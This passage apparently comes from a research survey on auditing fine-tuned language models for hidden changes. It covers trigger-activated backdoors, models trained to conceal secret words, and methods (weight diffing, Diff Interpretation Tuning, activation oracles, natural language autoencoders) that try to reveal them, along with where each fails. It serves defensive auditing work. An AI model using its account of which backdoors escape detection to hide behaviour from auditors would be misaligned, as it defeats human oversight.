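WeightWatch's success on backdoors planted through RL suggests that the top 20 directions can reveal a prominent change from RL, but they might miss a subtle one. Nobody seems to have tested this by planting a weak behaviour through RL and checking how many directions a method needs to find it. An update's strongest direction may represent the improvement in reasoning that the developer wanted, while a much weaker direction represents an unwanted side effect.

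To study what RL changed, an auditor should compare the model with the checkpoint immediately before RL, not with the pretrained model. A comparison with the pretrained model also includes the supervised update, and Cai and colleagues found that supervised updates were one to two orders of magnitude larger than RL updates. If the RL update is a tenth as long as the supervised one and points in an unrelated direction, it contributes only about 1% of the squared length of the combined update.

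Contrastive weight vectors may miss bad behaviour that a model learned through RL. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the updates of two RL models at the same layer are almost at right angles. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, because two updates can change the same weights in unrelated ways. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights but have a cosine of zero. If the updates from two RL runs that teach the same behaviour can also have a cosine near zero, a low cosine with an "evil" vector wouldn't show that an RL-trained model is safe. Researchers could test this by using RL to teach several models the same bad behaviour, then comparing their updates with a contrastive vector made by supervised fine-tuning and with updates from harmless RL runs.

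## Models trained to describe a difference in words

Most of the methods so far produce output that an auditor must interpret, such as a list of tokens, a latent or a singular direction. A language model can instead learn to describe the change in a sentence. One such method works on weight differences, and two others work on activations. They can often name a planted change, in one case even when it is hidden behind a trigger. But a language model can write a fluent description without evidence for it, so the description may reflect the describing model's training instead of the difference.

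### An adapter that makes a model describe its own change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). DIT trains one LoRA adapter that researchers can add to any fine-tuned version of the same starting model. With the adapter added, the fine-tuned model answers a question about what it learned from fine-tuning.

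Training the adapter requires thousands of fine-tuned models with known changes, so the researchers made their own. For their first test, they chose 4,760 topics, such as the NBA. For each topic, GPT-4o mini answered 270 everyday questions as a fan who works the topic into every answer, and the researchers trained a rank-1 LoRA on the answers. Each model was meant to mention its topic only if the prompt began with a trigger such as "Your SEP code is 432", with three random digits. On prompts with a wrong code or none, the loss penalized any departure from the starting model's predictions. Training each backdoored model on Qwen3 4B took about 29 seconds on one GPU and cost less than two cents, excluding data.

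The researchers then trained the adapter on 4,660 of the models by minimising

L(A) = −(1/n)·Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q; W + ΔWᵢ + A)

Here W is the starting model's weights, ΔWᵢ is one model's weight difference, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ is the correct topic. Training changes only the adapter, A. An auditor can then add the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same question, without needing the fine-tuning data or the trigger.

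For the remaining 100 models, o4-mini graded how close each answer was to the true topic, from 1 to 5:

| Starting model | DIT | 20 questions without the trigger | 20 questions with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.29 | 2.12 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.76 | 1.38 | 4.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.71 | 1.82 | 4.72 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.14 | 1.46 | 4.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.82 | 1.55 | 4.62 |

In the baselines, o4-mini guessed the topic from the backdoored model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. DIT did about as well without the trigger as this baseline did with it. An agent based on GPT-5.1, which could send 20 queries to both the original and the backdoored model, did worse than o4-mini did with the 20 fixed questions. On Qwen3 4B, even allowing 100 queries did not help the agent much.

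The adapter and the question were the same for all 100 models, so only the weight difference can explain why one model outputs "Harlem Renaissance" and the others output their own topics. The test is still fairly easy in one respect, because its topics came from the same list as the training topics. That list contains closely related topics (the test set alone has both quantum mechanics and quantum simulation), so the adapter had probably been trained on topics similar to many of those in the test.

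DIT also worked on kinds of triggers it had not seen in training. When the trigger was an invisible character, DIT scored 4.66 if the character came at the start of the prompt and 4.58 if it came at a random place. The adapter had trained only on rank-1 updates but did just as well on updates up to rank 64. With full fine-tuning, DIT scored 4.58 on Gemma 3 4B but 2.75 on Qwen3 4B, where 43% of its answers got the lowest grade. The Qwen models had learned their topics, since asking 20 questions with the trigger still scored 4.53.

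### Headlines, triggers and unfamiliar changes

The second test asks for a sentence instead of a topic. Goel and colleagues had GPT-4o mini invent 8,860 news headlines and expand each into 100 different stories, none of which was supposed to contain a sentence resembling the headline. They trained a rank-8 LoRA on each set of stories and a new adapter to state the headline, and again held out 100 models:

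| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DIT | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Summary of a story that the model writes | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| 20 questions about the model's training data | 1.98 | 2.25 |

DIT's advantage over the story baseline is modest. The researchers attribute it to extra details in the generated stories, which o4-mini sometimes included in its summary. The adapter was also trained on 8,760 examples of these headlines, while o4-mini was given five. But the baseline used the exact prompt from the fine-tuning data, which an auditor wouldn't normally know.

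DIT's mistakes are as fluent as its correct answers. One model had learned about a coalition that got armed officers removed from schools, but DIT described a coalition that got school uniforms removed. An auditor who read only that answer would have no reason to doubt it.

DIT failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to state the three-digit code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test codes right on any of the five starting models. Random guessing would get an average of only 0.5 right in these 500 attempts, so the adapter may have learned nothing. They speculate that finding a trigger is inherently harder because the adapter has to work backwards from whatever detects it, whereas to reveal the topic it only has to set off some version of the hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues, however, found some triggers near the top of the token lists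 that they decoded from the weights.

Each adapter also works only for the kind of change it was trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which adapter to use, and would probably get a plausible topic or headline from either. All the topic adapter's training examples had a topic to name, so it was never trained to answer "none". The researchers report no test on a fine-tuned model without a hidden topic, so it is unclear whether the adapter would name one anyway.

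DIT has passed tests on narrow changes, including triggered ones, but only where its training data contained thousands of changes of the same kind. Its developers did not test it on broad changes. They expect larger and more varied training sets to make it more general. Its scores on unseen triggers improved steadily with more training examples, but the hidden behaviour in those tests was still fondness for a topic.

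### Activation oracles on fine-tuned models

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a language model, called activation oracles, to answer questions about the original model's activations, which doesn't require a collection of fine-tuned models. They then gave the oracles activations from fine-tuned versions of the model that had not been used in training.

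The oracle was first tested on models fine-tuned to conceal information. On 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that play the word-guessing game Taboo, it named the hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On versions of Llama 3.3 70B that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%. These tests used the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the original model's, so they aren't model diffing in the strict sense.

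An oracle might succeed just by recovering the model's input text. To test whether oracles can do more, the researchers fine-tuned models on the favourite foods, sports and so on of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from "My name is" followed by a name. The answers don't appear in this text, so the oracle has to get them from what fine-tuning added. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The oracle can evidently recover some of what the models learned, but not most of it, at least from these few tokens.

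The researchers tested activation differences on six models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. They replaced ADL's readouts with the oracle's answers to "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", computed from the differences at the first ten tokens. A GPT-5 agent read ten of these answers and guessed the aim of the fine-tuning. Both the oracle and ADL averaged about 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the subject of the advice without noticing that the advice was bad. Higher grades may not have been possible, because half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat and only one of the six models became broadly misaligned.

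Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle is often wrong and answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. Their fine-tuned models all have narrow changes. The encoded instructions make one group's behaviour conditional, but the secret is in the prompt, so this doesn't test a triggered backdoor.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Oracles learn from questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead learns from activations alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor R tries to rebuild h from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

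‖h − R(z)‖²,  where z is a text sampled from V(h)

Because the verbalizer produces words, the error can't pass back through the text as it would through an ordinary network. The researchers therefore train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward for a better reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers make it readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the style of these summaries persists through the later training. The describer's training clearly influences its descriptions here, though the inherited style doesn't necessarily make the content wrong.

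Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied published NLAs for four models to activation differences. They subtract the starting model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same token, then rescale the result to the fixed length that the NLA expects:

N(δ) = √d · δ / ‖δ‖

where d is the number of dimensions. The verbalizer receives this vector in place of a word in its prompt. Rescaling removes all information about how much the model changed, so a tiny accidental difference may get just as confident a description as a large one. An auditor should therefore look at the length of δ as well.

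The paper examines whether adding or subtracting activations produces matching changes in their descriptions, whether an NLA still works on fine-tuned versions of its model, whether it can reveal the aim of the fine-tuning, and whether further training on differences helps.

To test the arithmetic, the researchers used word analogies such as king − man + woman. Across about 30,000 combinations, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected answer when the activations came from the words' own token positions, and they rarely mentioned the subtracted word. When the NLA never mentioned the answer for the third word alone, it still did so for the combination 77% to 82% of the time. The verbalizer therefore responds to the result of the subtraction.

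Subtracting one model from another is harder, though. Suppose every activation contains a common part m. Then

(m + king) − (m + man) + (m + woman) = m + (king − man + woman)

but

(m + x + change) − (m + x) = change

The analogy still looks like an ordinary activation because it keeps m. The model difference no longer contains m, so the researchers expect differences to be unfamiliar to the NLA.

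Whether an NLA still works after fine-tuning depends on how much the model changed. For most of the lightly fine-tuned models, the NLA reconstructed activations about as well as for the original. It did noticeably worse on the Taboo versions of Llama 3.3 70B, especially on prompts about the game. The paper's closest test of a broad change was Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The NLA reconstructed its activations too poorly to be usable.

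### Finding secret words and bad advice

The main test of model diffing used 20 Taboo versions of each of the four models. The researchers computed differences on 20 everyday prompts that never mention the game, sampled four descriptions of each difference, and checked whether any contained the secret word. For most of the Taboo models, a description from at least one token position contained the word. The best positions came before the user's prompt, in the system prompt and the chat-format markers. Activations there are the same for every conversation, so the auditor doesn't need a clever prompt, and the fine-tuned model doesn't have to write anything.

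An auditor who didn't know the secret word would still have to pick it out of many descriptions, and some words appear even in descriptions of models with a different secret word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured this by counting how often the descriptions of each model mentioned the other models' secret words. These false positives were rare for most words, but "book" appeared in 40% of the Qwen descriptions of models with a different secret word. Even if the NLA mentioned "book" in every description of the model whose secret word it is, that would be only 2.5 times the rate for the other models.

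They also compared methods on three versions of Qwen2.5 7B trained on bad advice, using ADL's agent and grading scale. The agent could not question the models when it had readouts from ADL, the oracle or the NLA. The black-box agent had no readouts but could ask five questions.

| Training data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
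| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

ADL did best on average, although it doesn't train a describer. With only three models and five runs each, it is uncertain whether ADL is better than the oracle. The NLA's main problem seems to be the style it learned in training, which hides the information the auditor wants. Its descriptions usually open with a label such as "Blog-style article tone" and mention the subject only in passing. The label recurs in nearly every description, so the agent treats it as the main finding.

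### Training the verbalizer on differences

To adapt the NLA, the researchers continued its reinforcement learning on activation differences from six Taboo models, mixed with word analogies. They added a bonus to the reconstruction reward:

reward = −(reconstruction error) + α·m

where m is 1 if the description names the correct word and 0 otherwise. They used seven other Taboo models to choose the settings and another seven for the final test.

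With α = 1, the share of descriptions of the Qwen test models that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Mentions of the other models' words mostly stayed below 2%, although the trained NLA mentioned "snow" in up to 12.6% of descriptions for models with other secrets. A correct word was now around 18 times as common as a typical wrong one, so the NLA hadn't simply learned to list likely secrets. On Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, mainly for words the NLA had already named occasionally.

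Training went wrong with a different setting, α = 0.5. After one pass through the data, nearly all descriptions of the Qwen validation models mentioned hints, secrets or guessing, at almost every token position. This was technically correct, because every model in the test plays Taboo, but the researchers conclude that the NLA was now describing the game regardless of its input. A test that used only Taboo models and checked only for words about the game would have given it an almost perfect score.

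Comparing Taboo models with one another can reveal a false secret word, but detecting a false claim that a model is hiding something would require control models fine-tuned on something else. The researchers did not test whether the specialised NLA is any better at describing bad advice, so its improvement could be limited to naming secret words.

### What a reader can check

NLAs also invent details when they describe a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's NLA made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and those that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for verifying individual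 claims.

Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased as training made the descriptions more useful. The results may differ because the studies used different models and measures. Chen proposes rewarding the verbalizer for describing a distribution of possible activations, which slowed this increase in three model families. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by changing the method, and found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks. Neither paper's results are about activation differences.

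Descriptions of differences are harder to check than descriptions of single activations. If an NLA describes an activation from a passage about Korean history, a reader can compare the description with the passage. A description of a difference can't be checked this way, because the passage doesn't show what fine-tuning changed. Recurrence is also less helpful, because "book" recurred in descriptions of models that had nothing to do with books. Measuring how much of δ the reconstructor can rebuild from the description might offer a partial check, but Blasi Núñez and colleagues report reconstruction quality only for whole activations.

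A useful control for all three methods would be a set of harmless models fine-tuned on varied subjects and in varied formats. An auditor could discount any description that also appears for these models, and test the rest by prompting or steering the suspect model. Running DIT on the harmless models would also provide its missing false-alarm rate.

No published work has tested activation oracles or NLAs on differences from a model with a triggered backdoor. NLAs might have particular trouble with one because their best results came from tokens before the user's prompt. A trigger in the prompt can't affect the activations on those tokens, so an NLA could find the backdoor there only if the backdoor also changed the model's activations without the trigger.
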